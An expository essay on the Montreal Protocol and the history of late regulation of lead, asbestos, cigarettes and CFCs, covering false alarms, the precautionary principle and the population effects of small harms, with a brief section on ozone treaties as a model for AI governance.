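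The companies acted next. On March 4, 1988, DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to senators that the evidence "does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions," according to *Du Pont*, a Greenpeace paper hostile to the company. Later that month, a panel of scientists convened by NASA reported that ozone was already declining over the northern hemisphere too. Within days, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

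Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end CFC production by 2000. Rich countries had consumed more than 80 percent of CFCs, and they set up a fund to help poorer ones switch. The United States later moved its own deadline to the end of 1995. Every member of the United Nations has now ratified the Protocol, and a 2016 amendment extended it to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), substitutes that do not damage the ozone layer but do warm the climate.

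### Why did it work?

Fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the CFC business, and DuPont alone had nearly a quarter of the world's capacity, so governments could negotiate with the producers and check what they did. But a handful of companies also made the lead additive for petrol, and that did not end its use any sooner. In Britain, having one powerful producer worked against regulation, because the government listened to ICI.

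The availability of substitutes alone can't explain the difference either. Refiners could have used alcohol or benzene instead of lead in the 1920s. DuPont's chemists had identified replacements for CFCs by the late 1970s but judged them too toxic or too expensive, and customers had no reason to pay more while CFCs remained legal. The substitutes reached the market only because governments made clear that CFCs would be phased out.

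Company interests distinguish CFCs from lead more clearly. Maxwell and Briscoe, who interviewed DuPont officials for *There's Money in the Air* (1997), point out that the aerosol ban had left American producers with too many factories and poor profits. Substitutes would sell for 5 to 10 times as much as CFCs and were hard to make, which would keep small competitors out. A refrigerator contains so little coolant that the substitutes would barely change its price. A DuPont manager later told MIT Sloan Management Review, in *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker*, that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle." Ethyl had no such prospect, because nobody could charge a premium for alcohol as a substitute for lead. In the lead case, it was General Motors whose interests changed, because of its catalytic converters.

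DuPont said it had followed the science. This is partly true, since two of its scientists modeled the effects of growing CFC production in 1986 and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. But when DuPont first supported international limits that September, the cause of the ozone hole was still in dispute. The company also expected the EPA to impose stricter rules at home if there was no treaty, so commercial interest probably made the science easier to accept.

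Sunstein gives most of the credit to the United States, whose government decided that a treaty was well worth its cost. President Reagan's Council of Economic Advisers found that the value of preventing skin cancer deaths far exceeded the cost of controls, even by the industry's own estimates. The United States would have gained by cutting CFCs even if no other country had joined. That explains American policy well, but not why Europe agreed to controls. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that European producers accepted limits reluctantly but could also expect to profit from substitutes in the long run.

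Skin cancer is easy to picture, which helped persuade American consumers in 1975, but Europeans had just as much reason to fear it and were mostly indifferent. The word "hole," which Rowland coined and The New York Times printed in November 1985, reached people in many countries. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, though not a scientific one. Bhartia and McPeters are more doubtful, and note that plans to phase out the gases existed before anyone discovered the hole. But those plans had produced only the Vienna Convention. Within two and a half years of the discovery, DuPont had changed sides, the US Senate had voted 80 to 2 for strong action, and governments had agreed on a treaty with numerical limits. The hole very likely sped up the response, though a single case can't show that the treaty would have failed without it. Farman wrote in *Halocarbons and Stratospheric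 Ozone* that the world had escaped "by good fortune rather than good judgement."

### The world avoided

Atmospheric scientists have modeled what would have happened if CFC production had kept growing. According to Morris, these "world avoided" studies found that the ozone layer would have been severely depleted worldwide by the middle of this century. Springer Nature Communities' *Tackling the climate crisis using lessons from the Montreal Protocol* estimates that the treaty prevented about 2.5°C of extra warming. CFCs, which are powerful greenhouse gases, would have caused 1.7°C of it. The other 0.8°C would have come from extra carbon dioxide in the air, because plants damaged by ultraviolet light absorb less of it.

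Estimates of the health effects vary widely, partly because they count different things. In the 1980s the EPA and the Council of Economic Advisers forecast more than five million extra skin cancer deaths in the United States by 2165 if ozone depletion continued. A presentation for the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) cites a United Nations figure of 20 million skin cancers and 130 million cataracts avoided. The two cancer figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for deaths and most skin cancers are not fatal. The forecast to 2165 also depends on assumptions about how much time people will spend in the sun and how well doctors will treat cancer in the next century.

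All these figures depend on assumptions about what would have happened without the treaty. In the mid-1980s the industry expected production to grow by several percent a year indefinitely. At 3 percent, it would have been ten times as large by 2065. But some countries had cut CFCs before the Protocol took effect, and by Sunstein's account the United States had good reason to continue alone. Some controls would probably have existed without the treaty, so the estimates are closer to the benefit of giving up CFCs than to the benefit of the treaty itself.

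Even with the action governments took, the European Environment Agency expected in 2001 that thousands of extra skin cancers would appear over the following fifty years among people who had grown up under a thinner ozone layer.

### Is Montreal a model for AI?

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), a proposal to confine the most advanced AI development to a single international institution, cites the replacement of CFCs as a precedent. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) is more cautious. It attributes the Montreal Protocol's success to scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for poorer countries, and warns that AI moves faster, involves more kinds of actor and brings more immediate competitive advantages. The scientific consensus was only partial in 1987, when scientists agreed that CFCs were dangerous in principle but not on what had caused the Antarctic ozone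 hole.

Others have proposed that AI treaties follow the ozone treaties' two-step method, in which states first agree on a general convention and later add specific protocols. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, prefer a hybrid with firm obligations from the start wherever states already agree. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) describes another plan for a convention with nine possible protocols. The ozone case gives some support to the hybrid, since the Vienna Convention had no effect on production until the Montreal Protocol added limits.

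AI is most comparable to CFCs in how few actors a treaty would need to regulate, at least if the aim is to restrict the largest AI systems, which only a few companies can afford to build. A CFC treaty could regulate the factories and ignore refrigerator owners. The comparison is weaker for AI systems that anyone can download and run, and weaker still for harm that comes from how hundreds of millions of people use AI every day.

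Finding a substitute is harder for AI than it was for CFCs. Refrigerators still kept food cold with a different coolant, so consumers lost almost nothing. If the harm from AI is that people stop exercising their own judgment, the obvious substitute is to do the thinking themselves, which is the effort they use AI to avoid. AI companies might design products that leave users more capable, but they would have DuPont's reason to ask for regulation only if they expected to earn more from those products, as DuPont did from its new coolants.

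Molina and Rowland also made a prediction that other scientists could check. They named the gas, the reactions and the altitude, and within a few years researchers were debating estimates of how much ozone would be lost. Those estimates were badly off. The early ones were too high by the consensus of the early 1980s, and later ones were far too low for Antarctica. But the mechanism was right, and research aircraft could look for the exact molecule it required. Nobody has a comparable account of how reliance on AI would erode people's judgment.

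Countries also face different incentives with AI than they did with CFCs. Sunstein argues that CFCs did not present a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party gains by refusing to cooperate even though all would be better off if everyone cooperated. A country that slows its own AI companies may fear that rivals will overtake it, so a treaty on the most powerful systems would face a difficulty that the Montreal negotiators largely escaped. Countries may not need a treaty to address slow harms to their own people. A government that took lead out of gasoline protected its own children whatever its neighbors did, and one that kept schools from relying too heavily on AI could expect most of the benefit to go to its own people.

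## What do the four histories show about recognizing harm late?

Governments took thirteen years to agree on limits for CFCs and about half a century to limit lead in gasoline, but these figures depend on the chosen start and end points. In the table below, a warning is the first time someone with relevant knowledge described the danger to officials or in print. A measure is effective if it lastingly reduced people's exposure.

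| Harm, and where | First credible warning | First strong study | First effective measure | Near-complete end of use | Recognition lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, United States | 1922: Clark's letter | 1979: Needleman's study of children's teeth | 1976: court upholds limits on lead | 1996 | 54 years |
| Asbestos, Britain | 1898: Deane's report | 1930: Merewether and Price's survey | 1931: dust rules for factories | 1999 | 33 years |
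| Cigarettes, United States | 1950: studies of lung cancer patients | 1950: the same studies | 1971: end of television and radio advertising | None; still on sale | 21 years |
| CFCs, international | 1974: Molina and Rowland's theory | 1985: British measurements over Antarctica | 1987: Montreal Protocol | End of 1995 in the United States | 13 years |

The lag for asbestos is only 33 years because the 1931 rules count as effective, but they did little for people outside the factories. If a measure has to protect most of the people at risk, the lag is 101 years, ending with the British ban of 1999, although industry had begun to give up asbestos well before then. The lag for CFCs shrinks to four years if the American ban on most CFC spray cans in 1978 counts. The ban is not in the table because growth in other uses soon made up for it. For cigarettes, the lag could reasonably end after 14 years,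 with the Surgeon General's report of 1964, since American consumption per adult had peaked the year before, or after 48 years, with the settlement of 1998.

The definition of "warning" is just as flexible. Lucy Deane reported injuries and a suspected cause, without any numbers. If that counts as a warning, the lag for cigarettes should be measured from before 1950, because some doctors were already blaming tobacco for the rise in lung cancer. If a warning has to rest on measurements, the lag for lead should be measured from Patterson in 1965, which shortens it from 54 years to 11.

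Counting the delay from the first strong study changes the order of the four cases. Britain regulated asbestos factories one year after Merewether and Price reported, and governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years after the British Antarctic measurements. American courts upheld limits on lead three years before Needleman published. Cigarettes become the slowest case, at 21 years. Nearly all of the delay for lead and asbestos came before anyone had studied the harm well, while all of the delay for cigarettes came afterward.

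### Four causes of delay

A harm can go unchecked because it has not appeared yet, because nobody has measured it, because people dispute the measurements, or because the authorities accept the measurements and tolerate the harm. The table below assigns the years between the first warning and the near-complete end of use to these four causes.

| Harm | Not yet apparent | Not measured | Measured but disputed | Accepted but tolerated |
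|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded gasoline, 1922–1996 | 1922–26 | 1926–65 | 1965–76 | 1976–96 |
| Asbestos, 1898–1999 | 1930–35 | 1898–1930 | 1935–65 | 1965–99 |
| Cigarettes, 1950–2026 | None | None | 1950–64 | 1964–2026 |
| CFCs, 1974–1995 | 1974–80 | 1980–85 | 1985–88 | 1988–95 |

These dates are judgments, and the causes overlap. Asbestos is the hardest case because scientists recognized its diseases one at a time. David Gee, who originated the European Environment Agency's project on late lessons, dated the recognition of asbestosis to 1929, lung cancer to 1954 and mesothelioma to 1959. In the table, the cancers have barely begun to show in the early 1930s, but some workers must already have had them. Gee also listed smoking in the 1950s as both a known and a suspected risk, which fits a decade when the evidence was strong but many doctors still doubted it.

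Only the years before anyone measured the harm count as ignorance. They make up 43 of the 74 years for lead, 37 of 101 for asbestos, 11 of 21 for CFCs and none of the 76 for cigarettes, because smoking's years of ignorance came before 1950 and are not in the count. Across all four cases, about two-thirds of the years came after somebody had measured the harm, or slightly over half if cigarettes are excluded.

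This fits the European Environment Agency's view that a lack of political will seemed "an even more important factor" than a lack of trusted information, which it gave in the preface to its 2001 report (quoted in the agency's *Science for precautionary decision-making*). But tolerating the harm was sensible in some of those years. Manufacturers needed time to replace the coolant in refrigerators, and a government may decide that adults should be free to smoke.

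People were also sometimes to blame for their ignorance. The European Environment Agency's *Twelve late lessons* distinguishes societal ignorance, when nobody knows, from institutional ignorance, when somebody knows but the decision-makers do not. CFCs before 1974 were a case of societal ignorance, because nobody knew they could destroy ozone. Lead in the decades after 1926 fits neither category well, because scientists knew what to measure but hardly anyone independent of the industry was measuring it.

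### The Late Lessons reports

The agency's two reports are the largest attempt to learn from histories like these. For the 2001 volume, the editors chose fourteen well-known hazards whose effects were understood well enough to judge how governments had handled them. They asked each author when the first credible warning came, what the authorities did, what losses resulted from their action or inaction, and what others could learn. The fourteen included asbestos and CFCs but not lead. The second volume, in 2013, added leaded gasoline and second-hand smoke, along with disputed cases such as mobile phones and nanotechnology. Together they contain 34 case studies.

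Many contributors had taken part in the events they described. Joe Farman wrote the chapter on CFCs, and Morris Greenberg, who co-wrote the asbestos chapter, had helped set up the first register of mesothelioma cases. The European Environment Agency also took advice on the 2013 volume's cases from the Collegium Ramazzini, an academy that Irving Selikoff helped to found. The contributors therefore knew their subjects well, but they had mostly been on the side of the people giving the warnings. The cases are not all about delay, and PreventionWeb counts five in the 2013 volume that illustrate the benefits of responding quickly.

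The first volume ends with twelve lessons, and the one about monitoring matters most for slow harms. Nobody systematically tracked the health of asbestos workers in the early decades, although the techniques of the time would have allowed it. The editors suspect that people assumed any serious harm would become apparent on its own in time to correct it, which was impossible with a latency of decades.

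People also attribute a disease to conditions that no longer exist. In 1906 Montague Murray told a British government inquiry that factories were now doing more to control dust, so asbestos disease was "not so likely to occur as heretofore." Others made the same claim after later improvements, and each time it took decades to find out that the new conditions were dangerous too.

The editors also argue that people can sometimes respond to ignorance before they have any evidence of harm. Chemists knew from the start that CFCs were new to nature, lasted a very long time and would spread everywhere. These facts didn't suggest damage to the ozone layer, but they meant that nobody could quickly fix a problem if one appeared.

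The most useful lesson is probably that "no evidence of harm" is not the same as "evidence of no harm." The agency's standard example is mad cow disease, which vets first identified in British cattle in 1986. The government's early position relied partly on the belief that cows did not pass the disease to their calves, but research to check this began only in 1989 and eventually showed that they did. Ministers kept citing the absence of evidence even though nobody was looking for any, and nobody ever surveyed how many infected cattle without symptoms were entering the food supply.

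A study that finds no harm is evidence of safety only if it would probably have detected any harm that existed. To do that, it needs enough people, enough time and the right test, and the 1926 committee's study of leaded gasoline lacked all three.

### The warnings that were wrong

The strongest objection to learning from these histories is that people remember them because the harm was real. The European Environment Agency acknowledged that all fourteen of its first cases were false negatives, meaning hazards that governments had wrongly treated as safe. Such cases can show how often real harms had early warnings, but not how often early warnings are right. The fourteen histories would be the same whether 14 or 1,400 other warnings from the period had been mistaken, but early warnings would have been right half the time in the first case and about 1% of the time in the second.

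The editors looked for false positives, cases in which a government acted on a warning about a danger that turned out not to exist. They asked industry representatives for examples. Some pointed to Lieberman and Kwon's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*, an American Council on Science and Health collection of about 25 cases. When the editors offered to print the strongest half dozen, those who had recommended the collection decided the cases were not robust enough.

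Allan Mazur of Syracuse University came closer to a base rate because he started from warnings instead of proven harms. He took 31 public controversies from 1948 to 1971 that an earlier researcher, Edward Lawless, had identified, and judged each with decades of hindsight. According to Resources for the Future's *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of Mazur's book, 18 of the 31 warnings, or 58 percent, were valid. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent, even if the sample were random. It was not random, because Lawless had collected warnings that became public controversies. Such a collection would probably have missed Clark's letter of 1922, which was private.

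Mazur also found that warnings were more often right when they came from ordinary research at a recognized scientific institution than from a government agent or a campaign group. Heavy publicity made no difference to whether a warning was right. By this rule, Molina and Rowland deserved more trust in 1974 than Deane, a government inspector, did in 1898, but both warnings were right, so the rule is only a guide.

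### Four out of 88

Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, collected and checked 88 cases that critics had called false positives. The agency's 2013 volume includes an updated account, Hansen and Tickner's *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. A case counted as a false positive only if a government had taken regulatory action against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the risk did not exist.

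| Category | Cases | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | People faced a genuine hazard | Acid rain |
| Jury still out | 32 | The evidence is uncertain or disputed | Mobile phones |
| Unregulated alarm | 11 | People raised an alarm but no government acted | Measles vaccine and autism |
| Risk defined too narrowly | 7 | Critics considered one danger and ignored others | Nuclear power |
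| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Reducing one risk could increase another | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False positive | 4 | A government acted against a risk that did not exist | Saccharin |

Some of the critics' examples of false alarms look odd now, including the destruction of the ozone layer, asbestos in schools, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke.

Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false positives is misplaced, but their count supports a narrower claim, that critics had found few proven cases of governments regulating something harmless. It is much weaker evidence about how often warnings are wrong. A warning can be mistaken even if no government acts on it, and the unregulated alarms include a supposed link between coffee and pancreatic cancer. The cases labeled "jury still out" may not be real dangers either. If all 32 of them proved harmless, the false positives would rise from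 4 to as many as 36.

Cox (2007) made a more damaging criticism in *Regulatory False Positives*. He argued that the reviewers had classed very uncertain risks as real on weak grounds, for example by treating a regulator's deliberately cautious assumptions as facts, or a statistical association as a cause. Reviewers using such criteria could miss false positives even if there were many. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, but say they published their criteria so that anyone could repeat the exercise.

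The Scientific Alliance, a group critical of the agency's report, objected on Cambridge Network that a scare cannot count as a false positive under this definition unless a government acts on it. The group wrongly said that the reviewers had left the vaccine question open, but its main point is fair. British parents who believed the vaccine scare vaccinated fewer of their children, even though health agencies everywhere kept recommending the vaccine.

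### A flu that never came and a sweetener that was safe

In early 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, and one of them died. The virus resembled the one behind the 1918–19 pandemic, which killed at least 40 million people, and President Gerald Ford's advisers recommended vaccinating the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million Americans had received the vaccine by December, when officials suspended the program because of reports of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. The syndrome was at least five times as common among vaccinated people as among others.

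One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Health officials thought distributing it at that point would take too long. Hansen and Tickner argue that even with hindsight the decision was not obviously wrong, since the flu could have killed millions.

Saccharin is a closer parallel to the slow harms. The United States required a warning label on the sweetener in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that the mechanism in rats did not seem to apply to people, and Congress dropped the label in 2000. Regulators were also slow to correct themselves on food irradiation. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its approval of irradiated canned bacon in 1968 after worrying results in animal studies, and did not approve irradiation for any other food until the 1980s.

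Hansen and Tickner suggest that false positives do less lasting damage because people can catch over-regulation quickly. That was true of the flu, which would either arrive that winter or not, but it was not true of saccharin. Disproving a slow harm can take as long as proving one, because researchers have to wait through the same latency period.

False alarms cost money, and Mazur points out that they also damage regulators' credibility, which makes it harder for regulators to deal with the next danger.

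### The dispute over precaution

The precautionary principle is the idea that governments should sometimes act against a serious threat before they have strong proof. The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in the 1990s that it stifles innovation and that many environmental alarms had little evidence behind them. He was at least partly wrong about acid rain, which he considered little or no threat to American forests. A federal research program reported in 1996 that acid rain had damaged high-altitude spruce and fir forests, though most forests showed no known damage.

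Sunstein, whose comparison of the ozone and climate treaties credits American self-interest, also objects to strict precaution in general. Regulation creates risks too, he argues, so a strict rule against taking risks would forbid both acting and not acting. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* describes this as half of a dilemma, in which a strong version of the principle refutes itself and a weak version gives no guidance.

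Nitrites in bacon are an example of Sunstein's point. They can form cancer-causing compounds in the body, but they also prevent botulism, an often fatal food poisoning, so a ban might have killed people. In 1978 American regulators instead lowered the permitted amount and required meat companies to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Regulators avoided the dilemma because they had an option between a ban and doing nothing.

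Defenders of precaution answer the dilemma by limiting when the principle applies. Persson (2016) lists circumstances that call for extra caution, such as when missing a real danger would be worse than acting on a false one. The philosopher Daniel Steel, whose book the Notre Dame review discusses, argues from history that too little precaution has done severe harm far more often than too much. But his argument depends on histories like these, so the selection problem applies to it too.

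The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution* blames much of the opposition to precaution on companies that fear short-term costs and on scientists who wait for very strong evidence. That may be true, but it does not answer Wildavsky or Sunstein, because opponents' motives do not affect whether the arguments against precaution are sound. The dispute continues in more recent cases. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) blames the spread of PFAS, the "forever chemicals," on American regulation's shift from precaution to formal risk assessment. Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, warns against extending precaution to information technology.

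A simple calculation shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose a warning has probability p of being right. Acting on it prevents a net harm H if it is right and wastes a cost C if it is wrong. Acting is better on average when p × H is greater than (1 − p) × C, which means when:

p > C / (C + H)

If the harm would be 99 times as large as the cost of a needless measure, acting on a warning makes sense even when it has just over a 1 percent chance of being right. If the two are equal, the chance has to be above 50 percent.

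In September 1854 the London doctor John Snow persuaded local authorities to remove the handle of a water pump that he believed was spreading cholera. Most experts rejected his theory, but about 500 people had died nearby in ten days, and if he was wrong the neighbors would only have had to fetch water from elsewhere. His case fits the European Environment Agency's view that the proof a government should require depends on how much harm it would do by acting needlessly or by failing to act. Wildavsky would reply that people tend to underestimate the harm of acting needlessly, because nobody can count the inventions that a rule prevented.

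### What the histories can show without a base rate

Nobody has a good estimate of p for warnings in general, so a government cannot use the four histories to decide whether an early warning justifies a ban. The histories are better evidence about how delay works, because that question concerns only harms that were real.

The four histories are most useful for what they show about measurement. Merewether and Price needed about two years to show what asbestos did to workers' lungs, but they did so thirty years after Deane's report. A good study is worth having whether it confirms a warning, as with lead, or refutes it, as with saccharin. It also usually costs far less than a ban, so a much lower probability of harm is enough to justify it. A government that is unsure how seriously to take warnings in general can still decide to have a particular one checked.

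Measurement alone did not end the delay. British officials acted on asbestos factories within a year, when the remedy was better ventilation and the factories could keep selling their product. Cigarette makers had no such remedy and kept disputing the evidence for decades. This suggests the delay after a good study depends mostly on what the remedy would cost the people who have to accept it, though four cases are too few to be sure.

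These patterns are not signs that a new warning is true. Cigarette companies denied a real danger, but a company falsely accused of selling something harmful would deny it too. Experts dismissed Henderson and Patterson, but they also dismiss people who are wrong.

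## How can an effect too small to notice in one person be large across a population?

A child who loses five or six IQ points to lead will probably look healthy at an ordinary medical examination. But she is more likely to do badly at school, drop out or end up in prison, the pediatrician Philip Landrigan explains in WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure* (2023). These are modest changes in the odds for any one child, but if all of a country's children lose five points, the number who score low enough for a diagnosis of intellectual disability roughly doubles. In a population shift like this, a small change in the average greatly changes the number of people at the extremes.

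### Five points

Test makers scale IQ scores so that the mean is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread, is 15. The scores roughly follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. To find the share of people who score below 70, first work out how many standard deviations 70 lies from the mean:

z = (70 − mean) / 15

When the mean is 100, z is −2, and about 2.3 percent of a normal distribution lies below that point. When the mean falls to 95, z is −1.67 and the share rises to 4.8 percent. The table gives the result for a population of 100 million.

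| IQ score | People, if the mean is 100 | People, if the mean is 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 55 | 135,000 | 383,000 |
| Below 70 | 2.3 million | 4.8 million |
| 85 to 115 | 68.3 million | 65.6 million |
| Above 130 | 2.3 million | 1.0 million |
| Above 145 | 135,000 | 43,000 |

The difference is hardly noticeable in the middle of the distribution, but the proportional change grows toward the ends. The number below 70 doubles, and the number below 55 nearly triples.

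Of the 100 million people who each lose five points, only the 2.5 million who would otherwise have scored between 70 and 75 cross the line at 70. *Applying methods of the global burden of diseases, injuries, and risk factors* notes that some estimates of the harm from lead counted a lower IQ only if it fell below 70, and that a later one added scores from 70 to 84. Counting only low scores leaves out most of the lost points, but a government may reasonably care more about a child who drops from 73 to 68 than about one who drops from 123 to 118.

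The number of people pushed below 70 also depends on a community's average score before exposure. According to *Social Ecology of Children's Vulnerability to Environmental Pollutants*, average scores are typically about 15 points higher in advantaged communities than in disadvantaged ones. Suppose the two averages are 100 and 85, with the same spread. A five-point loss then raises the share below 70 from 2.3 to 4.8 percent in the first community, and from 15.9 to 25.2 percent in the second. The same dose adds almost four times as many cases in the poorer community, and poorer children often absorb more lead, which would widen the gap.

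Reviewers at the U.S. Food and Drug Administration played down a British trial of artificial food colors because the effect on children's behavior was only 0.18 standard deviations. In *Synthetic Food Colors and Neurobehavioral Hazards*, Weiss (2011) replied that a loss of 0.2 standard deviations in IQ, or three points, would raise the number of American children with IQs below 70 from 1.75 million to 2.74 million. The comparison shows that an effect of that size can matter across a population, but it is not evidence that food colors lower IQ, which the trial did not measure.

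### The prevention paradox

A large number of people at small risk can produce more cases than a small number at high risk. The British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose made this point about prevention in *Sick individuals and sick populations* (1985), using figures on Down's syndrome in Britain. The risk was 0.7 per 1,000 births for mothers under 30 and 13.1 per 1,000 for mothers aged 40 to 44. But the mothers under 30 had 78 percent of all babies, so they had about half of the babies with Down's syndrome, while women of 40 and over had only 13 percent of the babies with the condition.

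In 1981 Rose gave the name "prevention paradox" to the fact that a measure that does a great deal for a population may do very little for each person who takes part. For example, most people who wear a seat belt today would have arrived safely without one.

Childhood lead exposure shows the same pattern. In *A Strategy for Comparing the Contributions of Environmental Chemicals and Other Risk*, Bellinger (2011) used blood tests from a national survey in 2005 and 2006 to estimate how many IQ points 25.5 million American children under about six had lost to lead. The table groups his results.

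| Children, ranked by lead in their blood | Number | IQ points lost per child | Total points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least exposed half | 12.8 million | 0.4 | 4.7 million |
| Next 40 percent | 10.2 million | 1.1 | 10.7 million |
| Next 8 percent | 2.0 million | 2.2 | 4.4 million |
| Most exposed 2 percent | 0.5 million | 6.1 | 3.1 million |

The children most exposed to lead each lost about 16 times as many IQ points as children in the less exposed half, but they accounted for only 14 percent of the total loss. Bellinger made the same calculation for diseases. A child with a brain tumor loses about 12 points on average, but so few young children get one that tumors accounted for about 37,000 lost points in all, compared with 23 million for lead.

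Rose distinguished two ways of preventing disease. A doctor can find and treat the people at highest risk, or a government can lower everybody's exposure a little. With lead, the first approach includes testing children's blood and cleaning up the homes of those with high results. The second includes taking lead out of gasoline, which helped children whose parents never suspected a problem. In *How many future dementia cases would be missed*, Walsh, Wallace and colleagues found that Rose's argument also held for dementia, since most cases over 29 years arose among people whom doctors would have considered at normal risk.

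The argument fails when nearly all cases come from an easily identified group, as *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* points out. Lung cancer is close to such a case. Marmot reports in *Economic and social determinants of disease* that 95 percent of the lung cancer deaths in a long study of British civil servants were among smokers. Persuading smokers to quit is then a better use of money than any measure aimed at the whole population.

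Rose also warned that small harms add up just as small benefits do. In a World Health Organization trial of clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, the treatment seems to have killed more people than it saved, although only about one patient in 1,000 a year had a fatal complication. He therefore thought that anyone proposing to give a new drug to a healthy population had to prove it safe, whereas there was some presumption in favor of removing an unnatural exposure. *Combating Disease Mongering* argues that doctors adopted Rose's main argument and forgot his warnings. Removing lead falls into the second, safer category because the body has no use for lead.

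### Adding up the harm

The largest estimate for the United States comes from *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood* (McFarland, Hauer and Reuben, 2022), which estimates that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points to lead, an average of 2.6 each. The study took blood tests of 11,616 young children from national surveys between 1976 and 2016, sorted each year's children into seven bands by blood lead level, and multiplied the number of people in each band by the IQ loss expected at its midpoint. People born from 1966 to 1970 had lost an average of 5.9 points. About 4.7 million people had had more than 30 micrograms of lead per deciliter of blood as children and had lost about 7.4 points each, but they account for only about 4 percent of the total.

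Nobody had tested a representative sample of American children before 1976, so McFarland and colleagues estimated the earlier levels from sales of leaded gasoline, assuming that the relationship between gasoline and blood lead from 1976 to 1993 had also held since 1940. The people with the largest losses were therefore mostly small children in years for which the blood levels are estimates. The estimates probably miss some children who lived with lead paint or lead pipes, but they are plausible because surveys in the late 1970s found averages of about 15 micrograms in white children aged three to five and 21 in Black children. A total of 824 million is a reasonable order of magnitude, but the method cannot support the nine-digit precision of the published figure (824,097,690).

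The economist Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana of the World Bank estimated in 2023 that children under five worldwide lost 765 million IQ points to lead in 2019. Low- and middle-income countries accounted for 95 percent of the loss, an average of 5.9 points per child there. WYSO reports that they also attributed about 5.5 million adult deaths from heart disease and stroke to lead that year and put the combined cost at $6 trillion.

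Other researchers agree that lead exposure increases deaths but dispute by how much. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington had estimated about 850,000 deaths for the same year. It counted only deaths that lead caused through high blood pressure, whereas Larsen and Sánchez-Triana added other routes, such as hardening of the arteries, by applying a model built on American data to the whole world. Michael Brauer, who led the IHME's work on lead, questioned their number, but his own team's preliminary estimate had by then risen to 1.57 million. The World Health Organization's figure of 3.5 million lies between the two teams' estimates. MDedge's *Lead exposure still global health burden* notes another weakness, that many countries have no blood lead measurements. Even the lowest estimate is a very large number of deaths, and death certificates hardly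 ever list lead as the cause.

The historian Robert Proctor estimates that cigarettes cause one death from lung cancer for every 3 or 4 million smoked. In *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation*, Jha (2020) counts deaths from all causes and estimates about one for every million cigarettes in the United States and Canada, and 1.3 in Britain. Someone who smokes 20 a day for 50 years smokes 365,000 cigarettes, which by Proctor's figure means roughly one chance in ten of dying of lung cancer.

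These averages do not give the effect of one more cigarette. Jha emphasizes that the risks are largest for people who start young and keep smoking, and that those who quit before 40 avoid nearly all the added risk of death. Years of smoking matter as well as the number of cigarettes, so the 100,000 a man smokes before quitting at 35 do much less damage than the 100,000 he would have smoked after 50.

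### Why studies miss small effects

Two groups of people always differ a little by chance, so a study needs enough people for a real difference to stand out. Statisticians call the probability that a study will detect an effect of a given size its power, and researchers usually aim for 80 percent. *Sample size calculations* (2022) follows this convention while calling it logically unsupportable. Lehr (1992), in *Sixteen S-squared over D-squared*, gives a rule that anyone can work out by hand:

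people needed in each group ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the effect size in standard deviations. The 16 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded up, where 1.96 comes from the usual 5 percent significance test and 0.84 from the 80 percent power.

| Loss in average IQ | d | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 0.33 | about 150 |
| 3 points | 0.2 | 400 |
| 1 point | 0.07 | 3,600 |
| 0.3 points | 0.02 | 40,000 |

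Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people. Even Needleman's study of lead in children's teeth was too small to reliably detect the four-point difference in IQ it found, so an equally careful researcher could have run the same study and missed it.

An average can also hide large effects in a minority of people. *Social Ecology of Children's Vulnerability to Environmental Pollutants* describes a hypothetical chemical that lowers the scores of 30 percent of children by a full standard deviation and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.3 standard deviations, so a study would need about 180 children in each group to detect the effect reliably, and most studies with 15 in each group would miss it. The Weiss paper describes a trial that avoided this problem by repeatedly giving 54 children both the food dye tartrazine and a placebo. The trial identified 24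 children who reacted consistently.

Larger samples reduce the error due to chance, but not confounding, which occurs when some other difference between the groups produces the result. Families who live beside busy roads may be poorer, and their children may score a little lower for that reason. Suppose researchers adjust for income and schooling as well as they can, and a difference of 0.3 points remains that has nothing to do with lead. If lead lowers scores by five points, this error hardly matters. If the real effect of some other exposure is 0.3 points, the error is as large as the effect, and a study of 80,000 people will give a precise estimate of the two combined.

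Comparison is even harder when everyone is exposed. Rose observed that if everybody smoked 20 cigarettes a day, researchers would conclude from every standard study that lung cancer was a genetic disease, because only inherited differences would separate those who got it from those who did not. Lead exposure was nearly that universal among American children in the 1970s.

Rose's remedy was to compare whole populations, or the same population at different times. He cited a possible link between soft drinking water and deaths from heart disease. The link was not visible within Scotland, where all the water was soft, but it was clear across Britain as a whole. Such comparisons can mislead, because towns with soft water may differ from other towns in many other ways.

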